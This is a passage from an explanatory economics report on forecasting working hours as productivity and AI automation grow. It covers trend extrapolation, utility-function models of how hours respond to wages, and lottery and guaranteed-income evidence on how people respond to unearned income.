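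This estimate is uncertain, partly because it values Medicaid at what it costs the government, though a healthy person might accept much less in cash instead. Valuing Medicaid at half its cost reduces its estimated effect from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent. Direct evidence on Medicaid is mixed. In Oregon, which allocated places by lottery, winners were 1.6 percentage points less likely to work, a difference that could be chance. When Tennessee cut its programme, employment among childless adults rose by 4.6 points for a 7.3-point fall in coverage, a far larger response than in Oregon.

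A more basic problem is that, in the model, everyone without a job prefers not to have one. A laid-off factory worker who cannot find another job looks the same as someone who chose to stay home, and if she signs up for Medicaid after losing her job, the benefit looks like the reason she isn't working. Health benefits probably did reduce American hours, but the model may well overstate how much.

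No single cause stands out in the other countries. Higher wages raised hours in all of them except Germany. Changes in benefits raised hours in Germany, Italy and Sweden, and lowered them in Britain, France and Spain.

### How the starting year changes the forecast

Extending the past trend in working hours can give very different forecasts depending on the starting year. The table below uses the latest OECD figures for annual hours per worker, as reproduced by JILPT. It shows the average rate of change from each of three starting years to 2024 and continues each rate to 2050.

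| Annual hours per worker | 2024 | 2050, on the trend since 1995 | 2050, on the trend since 2000 | 2050, on the trend since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,331 | 1,175 | 1,200 | 1,145 |
| Italy | 1,709 | 1,605 | 1,589 | 1,771 |
| Japan | 1,617 | 1,410 | 1,422 | 1,355 |
| United Kingdom | 1,512 | 1,449 | 1,497 | 1,509 |
| United States | 1,796 | 1,719 | 1,709 | 1,699 |

Annual hours per worker in Italy fall if the trend starts in 1995 or 2000 and rise if it starts in 2015, when the country was still recovering from a long slump. British hours barely change for two of the three start years, and Japanese hours keep falling for all three. Starting in 2020 gives an impossible forecast for Britain. Workers there averaged 1,207 hours in that pandemic year, and extending the trend from 2020 to 2024 gives about 6,500 hours in 2050, more than the waking hours in a year.

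A trend that looks plausible can still mislead if its cause won't continue. On Birinci and colleagues' figures, American hours per person fell by about 0.47 per cent a year between 2000 and the 2010s, almost exactly Boppart and Krusell's long-run rate. This match doesn't show that the United States has rejoined the historical trend. If Medicaid caused most of the fall, the fall will continue only if benefits keep expanding, and nearly a third of Americans are already enrolled.

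Projecting employment and hours per worker separately is safer, because in most rich countries they have moved in opposite directions for a generation. Employment cannot rise for ever, and hours per worker have been falling, though slowly, for as long as anyone has measured them. If American hours per worker kept falling at their average pace since 1830, they would reach Keynes's 780 a year in about 2290. At the pace since 1970, they would reach it in about 2425.

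## Modelling how hours respond to higher wages

Extending the past trend in working hours into the future assumes that productivity will keep growing at its old pace. If automation speeds up that growth, a forecaster needs a rule that predicts hours from wages rather than from the date. Economists build such rules from a utility function, a formula that scores each combination of spending and working hours by how much a person likes it. They assume the person picks the highest-scoring combination their wage allows.

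Given the same growth in wages, the working week never changes under one kind of utility function, shrinks forever under another, and shrinks for about a century and then levels off under a third.

All three rest on the condition that, at the best choice of hours, the benefit of working one more hour equals the burden. The benefit is the wage, *w*, times the value the person puts on one more unit of spending. The burden is how much she dislikes working that hour instead of having it free. If the benefit were greater than the burden, she would work longer. In the starting case, she has no unearned income and doesn't save, so her spending, *c*, equals her wage times her hours, *w* × *h*.

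### Hours that never change

Macroeconomists mostly follow King, Plosser and Rebelo (1988), in *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I*, who restricted people's preferences so that their model economy would grow at a steady rate. A common version is

utility = ln(*c*) − *D*(*h*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the score. *D*(*h*) is the person's dislike of working *h* hours, and each extra hour is worse than the one before. With a logarithm, one more unit of spending is worth 1/*c*, so someone who spends twice as much values an extra unit half as much. If *D*′(*h*) is her dislike of one more hour, the condition becomes

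*w* × (1/*c*) = *D*′(*h*)

Since *c* = *w* × *h*, the left side is *w*/(*w* × *h*). The wage cancels, which leaves

1/*h* = *D*′(*h*)

Her hours now depend only on how much she dislikes work. If she works 40 hours at 20 an hour, she also works 40 hours at 160. Each hour pays eight times as much, but she spends eight times as much and values each extra unit of spending an eighth as much, so the income and substitution effects cancel.

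These preferences fit the data on American hours per adult, which have been flat since 1950. Hansen and Wright, in *Real Business Cycle Theory*, treat this flatness as a long-run fact about growth. A forecaster who uses one of these models to study AI has therefore already assumed how wages affect hours in the long run.

### Hours that keep falling

Boppart and Krusell keep the steady growth but let the income effect win by a small margin. Their simplest example is a function that the economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed in 1981:

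utility = (*c*^(1−*s*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − *a* × *h*^(1+1/*e*)/(1 + 1/*e*)

The sign ^ means "to the power of". *s* sets how quickly extra spending loses its value, because one more unit of spending is worth *c*^(−*s*). When *s* is 1, the first part becomes ln(*c*) and hours stay flat again. When *s* is above 1, doubling a person's spending more than halves the value of an extra unit to her. *a* sets how much she dislikes work overall. *e* is the Frisch elasticity, the percentage by which her hours would rise if her wage rose by 1 per cent and an extra unit of money kept the same value to her.

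Her dislike of one more hour is *a* × *h*^(1/*e*), so the condition is

*w* × *c*^(−*s*) = *a* × *h*^(1/*e*)

Suppose her wage is multiplied by *g* and her hours by some unknown amount *x*. Her spending is then multiplied by *g* × *x*. The left side is multiplied by *g* × (*g* × *x*)^(−*s*) and the right side by *x*^(1/*e*). The two sides have to stay equal, so

*g*^(1−*s*) = *x*^(*s*+1/*e*)

and therefore

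*x* = *g*^(−*v*), where *v* = (*s* − 1)/(*s* + 1/*e*)

Hours are multiplied by *g*^(−*v*) and spending by *g*^(1−*v*). When *v* is zero, the two effects cancel. When *v* is positive, the income effect is stronger and hours fall as wages rise, and when it is negative, hours rise. For example, if *s* is 1.75 and *e* is 0.5, *v* is 0.2. The woman who earns 20 an hour for 40 hours would then cut her week to 34.8 hours if her wage doubled, and to 26.4 if it rose eightfold. With the eightfold rise, she would take most of the gain as spending, which would go from 800 a week to about 4,220.

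Boppart and Krusell also proved, more generally, that if hours (*h*) fall at a constant rate while spending (*c*), output and capital grow at constant rates, then *h* must appear in the utility function only multiplied by *c*^(*v*/(1−*v*)). In effect, the richer people are, the more they mind each hour of work.

They estimated *v* from long-run averages, with productivity growing by about 2 per cent a year and hours falling by about 0.4 per cent:

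0.996 = 1.02^(−*v*)

Taking logarithms gives *v* = 0.00401/0.0198, or about 0.2. With other averages, *v* is 0.25 if hours fall by 0.5 per cent a year, and 0.12 if they fall by 0.3 per cent while productivity grows by 2.5 per cent. A 1966 comparison of 18 countries by the economist Gordon Winston implies about 0.1. The best independent support comes from Jonathan Heathcote, Kjetil Storesletten and Giovanni Violante, who estimated 0.184 from household data in 2014. Their estimate implies that hours fall by about 0.37 per cent a year when wages grow by 2 per cent, which is close to the historical rate.

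The calibration attributes the whole long decline in hours to people's preferences. Boppart and Krusell defend this by arguing that, over a century or more, institutions such as working-time laws respond to preferences. If unions and laws shortened the working week for other reasons, part of *v* reflects politics, and hours might not fall as much in a country with weaker unions.

### Hours that level off

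Other economists explain the long decline by subsistence, the minimum that people must spend to live. Poor people work long hours because they have to pay for it, and as wages rise it takes fewer hours to earn. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2015) used this idea to explain why people in poor countries work more. Restuccia and Vandenbroucke (2012), in *A Century of Human Capital and Hours*, applied it to the United States. Leaving out the part of their model that deals with schooling, the utility function is

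utility = ln(*c* − *n*) + *b* × ln(*l*)

where *n* is subsistence spending, *l* is free waking time and *b* is the weight a person gives to it. She has 112 waking hours a week, so *l* = 112 − *h*. One more unit of spending is worth 1/(*c* − *n*), which is very large when she can barely cover her needs. One more hour of work costs her *b*/(112 − *h*). The condition is

*w*/(*c* − *n*) = *b*/(112 − *h*)

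Replacing *c* with *w* × *h* and rearranging gives

*h* = (112 + *b* × *n*/*w*)/(1 + *b*)

The term *n*/*w* is the number of hours she must work to pay for subsistence. As her wage rises it shrinks towards zero, and her week settles at 112/(1 + *b*). Restuccia and Vandenbroucke set their model so that this long-run week is 40 hours, which makes *b* equal to 1.8 here:

*h* = 40 + 0.64 × *n*/*w*

If subsistence costs 28 hours' pay a week, she works 58 hours, the American average in 1905. When her wage doubles, subsistence costs 14 hours' pay and she works 49 hours. Each further doubling halves the gap between her weekly hours and 40.

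In their full model, which includes schooling and longer lives, the working week falls from 58 hours for Americans born in 1870 to 42 for those born in 1970. The recorded week fell from 58 to 40, so the model reproduces 88 per cent of the fall, and rising wages account for nearly all of it. Over the same century the subsistence amount shrinks from 37 per cent of income to 5 per cent, which leaves almost nothing in the model to push hours down further.

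The 40-hour floor is an assumption based on the stability of the American week in recent decades. Subsistence may not stay fixed. If the spending people regard as necessary rises in proportion to their wages, as Keynes's relative needs might, *n*/*w* never falls and the working week does not shorten.

### Telling the models apart

The table starts all three models at 58 hours, with *v* at 0.2 and the simplified subsistence formula.

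| Wage, compared with the start | Years needed at 2 per cent growth | Effects cancel | Income effect slightly stronger | Subsistence need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 times | 35 | 58 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 times | 70 | 58 | 44 | 44.5 |
| 8 times | 105 | 58 | 38 | 42 |
| 16 times | 140 | 58 | 33 | 41 |
| 80 times | 221 | 58 | 24 | 40 |

The last two columns differ by less than two hours until wages have risen about fourfold. After a century of 2 per cent growth they give 39 and 42 hours, and the recorded American figure is 40. The historical data rule out a constant week over that period, but they provide little basis for choosing between the two models whose forecasts differ most.

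Differences between high-paid and low-paid workers are a better test. Restuccia and Vandenbroucke use figures from the economist Dora Costa, who found that in the 1890s the lowest-paid tenth of American men worked 10.99 hours a day and the best-paid tenth 8.95. By 1973 the figures were 8.83 and 8.22. With a single *v* for everyone, equal growth in wages cuts everyone's hours by the same percentage, so the gap would close only if pay became more equal. A subsistence need can explain the narrowing, because low-paid workers benefit more when higher wages make that need easier to meet. In the model, the best-paid group's hours rise from 81 to 95 per cent of the lowest-paid group's, close to the 93 per cent recorded in 1973. But the model also puts both groups' working day in 1975 more than an hour below Costa's 1973 figures.

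The slower decline since 1970 favours Boppart and Krusell over the subsistence formula. American hours per worker outside farming have fallen by 0.21 per cent a year since then. If wages had grown by 2 per cent a year, a *v* of 0.2 would have meant a fall of 0.4 per cent a year, and the subsistence formula a fall of about 0.14 per cent a year between 1975 and 2015. Typical American wages grew more slowly than that, which lowers both predictions, so the one based on *v* moves closer to the actual fall and the subsistence formula's moves further from it.

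Many economists believe that high earners in rich countries today work longer hours than low earners, which would be a problem for any model with a strong income effect. Boppart and Krusell reply that the evidence is mixed, citing Heathcote and his colleagues, who found that people with higher wages worked shorter hours after controlling for age and year. Boppart and Krusell add that people may work long hours while their pay is temporarily high, or may earn more because they mind work less. They acknowledge that these points don't settle the question.

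The subsistence model probably better describes the escape from very long hours, but its floor on hours is a poor basis for a forecast. Workers in Germany already average under 26 hours a week over the whole year, counting holidays and part-time jobs. For projections several decades ahead, a positive *v* is the safer central assumption, with a levelling-off as the main alternative.

### How far off a 15-hour week is

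Suppose a worker averages 36 hours a week, close to the average for Americans with jobs. To find the rise in productivity that would take her to 15, set 15 = 36 × *g*^(−*v*) and solve for *g*:

*g* = (36/15)^(1/*v*) = 2.4^(1/*v*)

With *v* at 0.2 this is 2.4 to the power of 5, or about 80.

| Value of *v* | Basis | Rise in productivity needed | Years at 2 per cent growth | Years at 10 per cent growth |
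|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Hours fall 0.5 per cent a year, productivity grows 2 per cent | 33 times | 177 | 37 |
| 0.20 | Hours fall 0.4 per cent a year, productivity grows 2 per cent | 80 times | 221 | 46 |
| 0.184 | Household data | 117 times | 240 | 50 |
| 0.12 | Hours fall 0.3 per cent a year, productivity grows 2.5 per cent | 1,500 times | 368 | 77 |

Because *v* is in the exponent, modest differences in *v* produce very large differences in *g*. The waiting time is less sensitive to *v* because it is proportional to 1/*v*. Even at 10 per cent growth, a *v* within this range puts the 15-hour week several decades away.

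If productivity rose 80-fold, people could work 15 hours a week and still spend about 33 times as much as now. Keynes expected a 15-hour week to arrive when people were only four to eight times as rich as in 1930. For the British week to fall that far from its 1931 level of 48.1 hours, *v* would have had to be between 0.36 and 0.46, about twice what the historical record supports.

The 10 per cent column also assumes that people would respond to fast growth exactly as they responded to slow growth. People in the model adjust their hours at once, but real workers have mortgages, careers and employers who expect a full week, so hours could lag well behind wages.

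Some current work on AI assumes a weaker income effect than any in the table. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a MaCurdy-type utility function, and their main case sets *s* to 0.6 and *e* to 0.5. In the formula above, that makes *v* about −0.15, so a doubling of productivity would lengthen the working week by 11 per cent. At the strongest income effect they try, *s* is 1 and the income and substitution effects cancel. None of their cases would reproduce the long historical decline in hours. They chose the range partly to fit how lottery winners change their work, which is evidence about unearned income, not wages. The choice of range matters because they find that income effects decide whether AI raises or lowers hours in the long run.

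### Testing the models on Britain

Crafts supplies the figures for a simple test. British men did 2,500 hours of market work in 1931, or 48.1 hours a week averaged over the whole year. By 2011 consumer spending per person had risen 4.68-fold, slightly less than output per person, so a fivefold rise is a reasonable approximation.

In the model, when productivity rises by a factor of *g*, spending rises by a factor of *g*^(1−*v*). With *v* at 0.2, a fivefold rise in spending means that *g*^0.8 = 5, so productivity rose about 7.5-fold. Hours should then have fallen by a factor of 7.5^(−0.2), or 0.67, from 48.1 to about 32. The recorded average in 2011 was about 35.

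The model therefore predicts a fall of 16 hours, against an actual fall of nearly 13. That is much closer than the constant week predicted by King, Plosser and Rebelo's model. A *v* of 0.16 would have matched the record exactly, but productivity would then have to rise about 240-fold, instead of 80-fold, to bring about a 15-hour week.

The fit gets worse over time. Based on spending per person, the value of *v* that matches the fall in hours is about 0.19 for 1931 to 1981 and about 0.14 for 1981 to 2011. This could be an early sign that hours are levelling off, though 30 years of data from one country is weak evidence.

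Retirement is another possible reason. Crafts points out that a man's life expectancy at 65 rose from 11.4 years in 1931 to 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times as much in savings to maintain the same spending in retirement. A man who goes half-time at 55, with a pension that would have been two thirds of his final salary, loses half his pay for ten years and half his pension for the rest of his life. That costs him 8.8 years' full pay at the 1931 life expectancy and 11 years' at the 2011 one. Living longer made a short week in middle age more expensive, and the basic model leaves this out.

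The test has two further weaknesses. Spending per person grew partly because more married women took jobs (10 per cent had one in 1931 and 49 per cent in 1971), but the calculation attributes all of that growth to higher wages for men. The result also depends on how hours are measured. In the weeks they worked, men averaged about 50 hours in 1931 and 40 in 2011, which seems to fit the subsistence model's 40-hour floor. But holidays also grew longer, and averaged over the whole year, British men's weekly hours are already well below that floor.

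### What the forecast takes for granted

The formula describes a representative household, a single household that earns the average wage, does all the work and owns all the capital. Boppart and Krusell showed that their result also holds in a standard model where people differ in wages, luck and savings. Olsson, Boppart and Krusell (2023), in *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing*, also allowed people to choose whether to work at all. In their model, hours fall towards zero as productivity rises, while the distribution of hours and spending across households stays much as it would be without growth.

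The result is less reassuring if only some people's wages grow. Suppose two people each work 40 hours at the same wage, and then one person's wage quadruples. The average wage is now 2.5 times as high, and with *v* at 0.2 a representative household would cut its week to 33.3 hours. But the person with the higher wage would work 30.3 hours and the other would still work 40, an average of 35.2. The representative-household forecast therefore overstates the fall in hours, and the person whose wage didn't change gets no extra free time.

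The other assumption is that income from capital keeps pace with wages. Suppose unearned income, *T*, is always a fixed fraction *k* of what a person earns from work, so that

*c* = *w* × *h* + *T* = (1 + *k*) × *w* × *h*

If her wage is multiplied by *g* and her hours by *x*, her spending is still multiplied by *g* × *x*. The unearned income shortens her week at every wage, but her hours are still multiplied by *g*^(−*v*). This holds only while *k* is constant, which requires a constant labour share.

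Boppart and Krusell assume this as part of balanced growth, in which output, spending and capital all grow at constant rates. In their model, technology raises what each hour of human work can produce, so wages rise with it. *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023) derives falling hours in a model where different generations live side by side. That model also needs a constant return on savings and wages that grow as fast as technology.

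Full automation could let output keep growing while wages stall or fall, because machines that can do every task replace hours of human work instead of making them more productive. Employers would not pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. As firms added machines, the extra income would go to the machines' owners. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a milder version, in which each unit of AI capital displaces a fixed amount of labour. In that model, adding AI capital reduces income from work, while output stays the same or rises.

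In that case *k* rises every year and *g*^(−*v*) no longer gives the change in hours. The change would instead depend on how far wages and unearned income diverge and on who receives the unearned income. The assumption already looks doubtful for the United States, where the labour share of business output has fallen since 2000. As a result, for every dollar paid for work, the amount going to everything else has risen from about 56 cents to 89 cents.

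## Measuring how people respond to unearned income

Once income from machines grows faster than pay, forecasting working hours requires knowing both wages and how much less people work when they receive money they did not earn. Economists measure this response with the marginal propensity to earn, the change in a person's earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Suppose the worker who earns 20 an hour and works 40 hours a week now also gets 800 a week in unearned income. If her marginal propensity to earn is −0.1, her weekly earnings fall by 80 and she works 36 hours. If it is −0.5, they fall by 400 and she works 20 hours. Careful studies have produced estimates near both figures.

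### Why researchers study windfalls

Comparing people with unearned income to people without it gives misleading answers. A woman with large dividends may have them because she worked long hours for thirty years and saved, in which case her taste for work explains both her income and her hours. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, cites a survey of such research on American men that found estimates from −0.70 to 0.08. In the 1970s researchers ran randomised trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees people a sum and withdraws part of it as they earn more. Those trials raised incomes but also lowered the reward for an extra hour of work, so they mixed the income effect with the substitution effect.

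Lottery prizes let researchers separate the income effect from the substitution effect. Chance decides who wins and how much, and the prize doesn't change the winner's wage. She also keeps the money whether or not she works, whereas a person can lose Medicaid by taking a job. If she works less after winning, the reason is the income effect.

### Lottery winners

Imbens and colleagues surveyed people who played a Massachusetts state lottery between 1984 and 1988, and obtained their Social Security earnings records for the six years before and after. The sample included 237 winners of large prizes, paid in 20 yearly instalments averaging 55,000 dollars, and 259 people who won a single prize of 100 to 5,000 dollars.

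The winners earned 1,877 dollars a year less after winning than before, while the comparison group earned 448 dollars more. Dividing the difference by the average annual prize of 55,000 dollars gives a marginal propensity to earn of −0.042. But a few very large prizes pull this figure towards zero. The 43 biggest winners received an average of 160,000 dollars a year and had earned about 17,300 before, so even if all of them had quit, their earnings would have fallen by only 11 cents per dollar of prize money. Leaving them out, or allowing each extra dollar to have less effect as prizes grow, gives about −0.10, and adjusting for the instalments ending after 20 years gives −0.11. Only 46 per cent of the people surveyed replied, and winners of larger prizes replied less often.

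Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues avoided that problem in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* by using Swedish government registers. They followed about 201,000 people aged 21 to 64 who had played one of three lotteries: a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest, a monthly subscription that raises money for the Social Democratic Party, and a scratch card. People who buy more tickets win more, so the researchers compared only players with the same chance of a given prize, such as subscribers with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw.

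For every 100 kronor won, annual earnings before tax fell by about 1.1 kronor and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, about 140,000 dollars, cut annual earnings by 5.5 per cent of the average. Cesarini and colleagues used a model of working life to estimate the change in lifetime after-tax earnings per krona won. It ranges from −0.17 for a winner aged 20 to −0.04 for one aged 60. The yearly response is similar at all ages, but younger winners have more working years left in which to take time off. An earlier version of the study (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) put the average at −0.11, the same as in Massachusetts.

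The American response looks much larger in tax records. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, compared people's earnings before and after they won state lottery prizes between 1999 and 2016. Household earnings fell by about 2.30 dollars a year for every 100 dollars of extra wealth. The Swedish figure, including spouses' earnings, is about 1.35.

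A prize is a stock of wealth, so it has to be turned into a yearly income before anyone can calculate a marginal propensity to earn. If a household spreads 100 dollars evenly over *N* years at an interest rate of *r*, it has

yearly amount = 100 × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*N*))

With *r* at 2.5 per cent and *N* at 32 years, that is about 4.60 dollars a year. Earnings fall by 2.30 dollars, half of that amount, so the marginal propensity to earn is −0.5, the average that Golosov and colleagues report. They got a similar result with a second method, which uses households' recorded income from capital and requires no assumption about how people spread their winnings. For each extra dollar a year, earnings fall by 50 cents and taxes by 10 cents, so the household has 60 cents more to spend.

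### Guaranteed income trials

Lottery players choose to play, and few of the people a guaranteed income might support win large prizes. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) tested regular payments on 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, about $29,900 on average, in parts of Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50. The payments were tax-free and did not depend on work.

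Recipients' own income, not counting the payments, fell by about 1,800 dollars a year compared with the other group. Dividing this by the difference in payments, which was 950 dollars a month or 11,400 a year, gives a marginal propensity to earn of −0.16. Household income fell by about 3,200 dollars, which gives −0.28. The household estimate is less certain because Vivalt and colleagues scaled it down from survey answers that showed a fall of 4,300 dollars. Both calculations assume that people saved none of the money.

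*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points in surveys and employers' records combined, 2.3 points in surveys alone and 6.6 points in employers' records alone. A summary on the Digital Government Hub website gives a fall of about 2 points, a figure from before the paper was revised. Most of the drop in hours came from fewer recipients having a job, not from shorter working weeks. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, and 44 per cent of those employed at the start would have preferred to work more or less than they did.

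The participants also kept time diaries on a phone app. Recipients spent about 12 minutes less a day on paid work and about 12 minutes more on leisure, with slightly more of the extra leisure spent with other people than alone. They spent five more minutes a day travelling for reasons other than commuting. Time spent on childcare, exercise, job search and self-improvement hardly changed. Users of a forecasting website had expected much larger increases in leisure. Their median forecasts were 4.7 extra hours a week of social leisure and 2.9 of solitary leisure, while the actual increases in the final year were 0.8 and 0.5. The same people expected work to fall by only 1.4 hours a week, which would not free enough time for the leisure they forecast.

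Recipients who lost or left a job took 0.8 months longer to find another, on top of an average of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better paid. They reported being happier in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

Other trials seem to show no reduction in work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 122 American pilots. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of recipients with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, and a small trial can easily show a rise by chance. Finding no change in employment also doesn't rule out a fall in earnings. Baby's First Years paid low-income mothers 333 dollars a month, and its evaluators found no change in the mothers' employment. But when Vivalt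 and colleagues converted its earnings results to a marginal propensity to earn, they got −0.25.

The German pilot, whose results came out in 2025, paid 107 people living alone 1,200 euros a month for three years. They went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. But this pilot also had too few recipients to reliably detect a fall in hours as small as the one in Texas and Illinois.

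Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 mostly tested the substitution effect rather than the response to unearned income. It paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, about as much as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, and let them keep the money if they found work. The payment therefore added little to their income while they were unemployed, but increased what they gained from taking a job. Recipients worked about six days more over a year than the comparison group, though a change in the benefit rules partway through makes that difference hard to interpret.

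### Payments to whole populations

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no fall in the share of people with a job, and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the share working part-time. They attribute this to residents spending the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets some people's wish to work less.

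But the dividend is small, at 1,606 dollars in 2019 according to Vivalt and colleagues. With a marginal propensity to earn of −0.28, a resident paid 20 dollars an hour would work about 26 minutes less a week, a change that would be hard to see in a state's statistics.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared its casino profits with its members since the 1990s. Randall Akee and colleagues found that parents who received the money, several thousand dollars a year, were no less likely to work. These payments are larger than Alaska's dividend and last longer than any trial's. But the study was mainly about children, and looking at whether parents have jobs can miss changes in their hours.

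### The estimates on one scale

The last column of the table gives a comparison by Vivalt and colleagues that covers one person's earnings and divides each payment among the adults in the household. This changes their own figure from −0.16 to −0.27.

| Study | Payment | Marginal propensity to earn, as first reported | On a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbens and colleagues, Massachusetts | 20 yearly instalments, average 55,000 dollars | −0.11 | not calculated |
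| Cesarini and colleagues, Sweden | Mostly lump sums | −0.17 at age 20 to −0.04 at age 60, after tax | −0.27 |
| Golosov and colleagues, United States | Mostly lump sums | −0.50, whole household | −0.43 |
| Vivalt and colleagues, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 dollars a month for three years | −0.16, or −0.28 for the household | −0.27 |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | 333 dollars a month for six years | not reported | −0.25 |

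Much of the disagreement disappears on the common scale, but this depends on assuming that lottery winners spread their prizes over the rest of their lives and that people with monthly payments spend the money as it arrives. If lottery winners also spent everything at once, the estimate for Golosov and colleagues would be −0.02. If the recipients in Texas and Illinois had spread their payments over a lifetime, the estimate for them would be −2.61. They would then have given up $2.61 of earnings for each extra dollar of the payments they budgeted to spend, which makes no sense.

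Under the usual assumptions of standard theory, a person who knows that a payment will end after three years spreads the money over time, saving about 90 per cent of it and using only about 95 dollars a month more than someone in the comparison group. But the recipients' earnings alone fell by 150 dollars a month, their recorded spending rose by 284, and they saved very little. They may have been too short of money to save, or people may treat a monthly payment as income and a lump sum as wealth. Income from automation would probably reach most people as regular payments, so the trial is the better guide to how they would spend it.

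The three-year cash trial is a better guide to how people respond to temporary payments than to permanent ones. People who leave a job for three years risk returning to a worse one. The trial's effect on work grew after the first year, then shrank on some measures towards the end, when recipients began to look for jobs more actively. A permanent payment of the same size could therefore have a larger effect.

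The response also varies with people's existing income. For every 100 dollars of prize money, the poorest quarter of American lottery winners cut their household earnings by 1.30 dollars a year and the richest quarter by 3.10. Part of this gap arises because an hour off reduces earnings more for someone on a higher wage. Vivalt and colleagues also found larger cuts among people above the poverty line, so results from poor households probably understate how much a payment to everyone would reduce total earnings.

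In Massachusetts, lottery winners aged 55 to 65 cut their earnings by about 17 cents per dollar more than younger ones, probably because some retired early. But the Swedish results imply that younger winners respond most over a lifetime.

Taxes and measurement explain some of the gap between the two American lottery studies. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American work overstated how much wealth winners gained and understated how far their earnings fell. Prizes are taxable in the United States, and if tax took 30 per cent of each instalment, the Massachusetts figure would go from −0.11 to about −0.16, so tax alone cannot explain the whole gap. The Massachusetts study also left out spouses' earnings. Even with comparable measures, Golosov and colleagues find a larger response in the United States than in Sweden or the Netherlands, and they warn against using one country's estimate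 to forecast the response in another.

### What the estimates imply for wages

Studies of windfalls also provide a check on *v*, which sets how fast hours fall as wages rise. In the MaCurdy utility function, let *m* be the fall in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income, leaving out taxes and saving. After receiving one dollar, a person spends 1 − *m* of it and gives up *m* in earnings. If she had no unearned income before, her best choice of hours requires

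*s* × (1 − *m*) = *m*/*e*

The left side is how much less she now values extra spending, and the right side is how much less she minds an extra hour of work, both in proportion to her income. Combining this with *v* = (*s* − 1)/(*s* + 1/*e*) gives

*v* = *m* − *e* × (1 − *m*)

The first term is the income effect and the second is the substitution effect. Cesarini and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.15, below the 0.5 used in the earlier examples.

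| Fall in earnings per dollar (*m*) | *v* if *e* is 0.15 | *v* if *e* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The long historical decline in hours implies a *v* of about 0.2. That fits the estimate for American households from Golosov and colleagues if *e* is 0.5, and the household estimate from the trial if *e* is 0.15. It does not fit the Massachusetts estimate, because *v* can never be larger than *m*. Unless a forecaster thinks laws and unions caused most of the historical decline, she contradicts herself if she assumes both that hours will keep falling as they did in the past and that people given money will hardly change their hours.

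### What the studies cannot show

All these estimates come from changes that did not affect the rest of the economy. A thousand people spread over 19 American counties are too few to change what employers offer. If everyone received 1,000 dollars a month and wanted to work less, employers would have to offer better pay or shorter weeks to keep staff, which would draw some people back. Spending the money might also raise the prices of things in limited supply, such as housing. Norms could instead reduce work further, since time off is worth more when friends are free too, and people may find it easier to stop working when many of their neighbours have stopped. Alaska's dividend reaches everyone in the state, but it is too small to test these effects.

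The money in these studies also came from other lottery players or from donors, whereas a government would have to raise it. If it taxed wages, people would keep less from each hour of work, which would bring back the substitution effect that windfall studies exclude by design. None of the studies paid people while machines were lowering their wages, the combination that matters most for forecasting full automation.

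Hardly anyone in the trials could have lived on the payments permanently. The closest evidence on how people with that much money behave comes from the 43 biggest lottery winners in Massachusetts, who were 50 years old on average and received about nine times their previous earnings every year for 20 years. In the year before they won, 70 per cent of them had earnings from work. Six years after winning, 33 per cent did, compared with 57 per cent of small-prize winners.

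## Accounting for the reasons people keep working

Some of the biggest lottery winners kept working although they no longer needed the pay, and most people in rich countries work much longer than Keynes expected. Economists have proposed several reasons, which lead to different forecasts. If new products keep people wanting more, hours will fall slowly however fast wages grow. If people work long hours because their incomes are insecure, better insurance could shorten the working week even if wages don't grow.

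### New goods and insatiable wants

The economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo replied to Keynes in a chapter of Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008). Keynes thought people would eventually satisfy their absolute needs. Becker and Rayo argue that even these may be relative, because people judge what they have against what they had before and what their peers have. People enjoy a purchase until they get used to it, and then they want another. Becker and Rayo also point out that Keynes paid almost no attention to future inventions, though he had seen the arrival of cars, radio and films. They add that people will always want longer and healthier lives.

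Hours can fall even if people always want to spend more. In the MaCurdy utility function, this happens when extra spending loses its value quickly enough. New products slow that loss because there is always something better to buy, so Becker and Rayo have given a reason to expect a *v* close to zero. They think zero fits the record since 1960 fairly well. The earlier record is evidence against their argument, since electric light, cars, radio and television all reached American homes while the working week was still shrinking.

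New products can also make free time more attractive. *Technological progress, the supply of hours worked, and the consumption-leisure complementarity* attributes the fall in working hours partly to the growing supply of goods that people enjoy in their free time. People have to earn the money for a television, but they also need time off to watch it. A streaming subscription costs little and can fill many evenings, so it encourages shorter hours more than an expensive medical treatment that takes little time. A forecaster who expects AI to produce mainly cheap entertainment should therefore expect shorter hours than one who expects it to produce costly ways to live longer.

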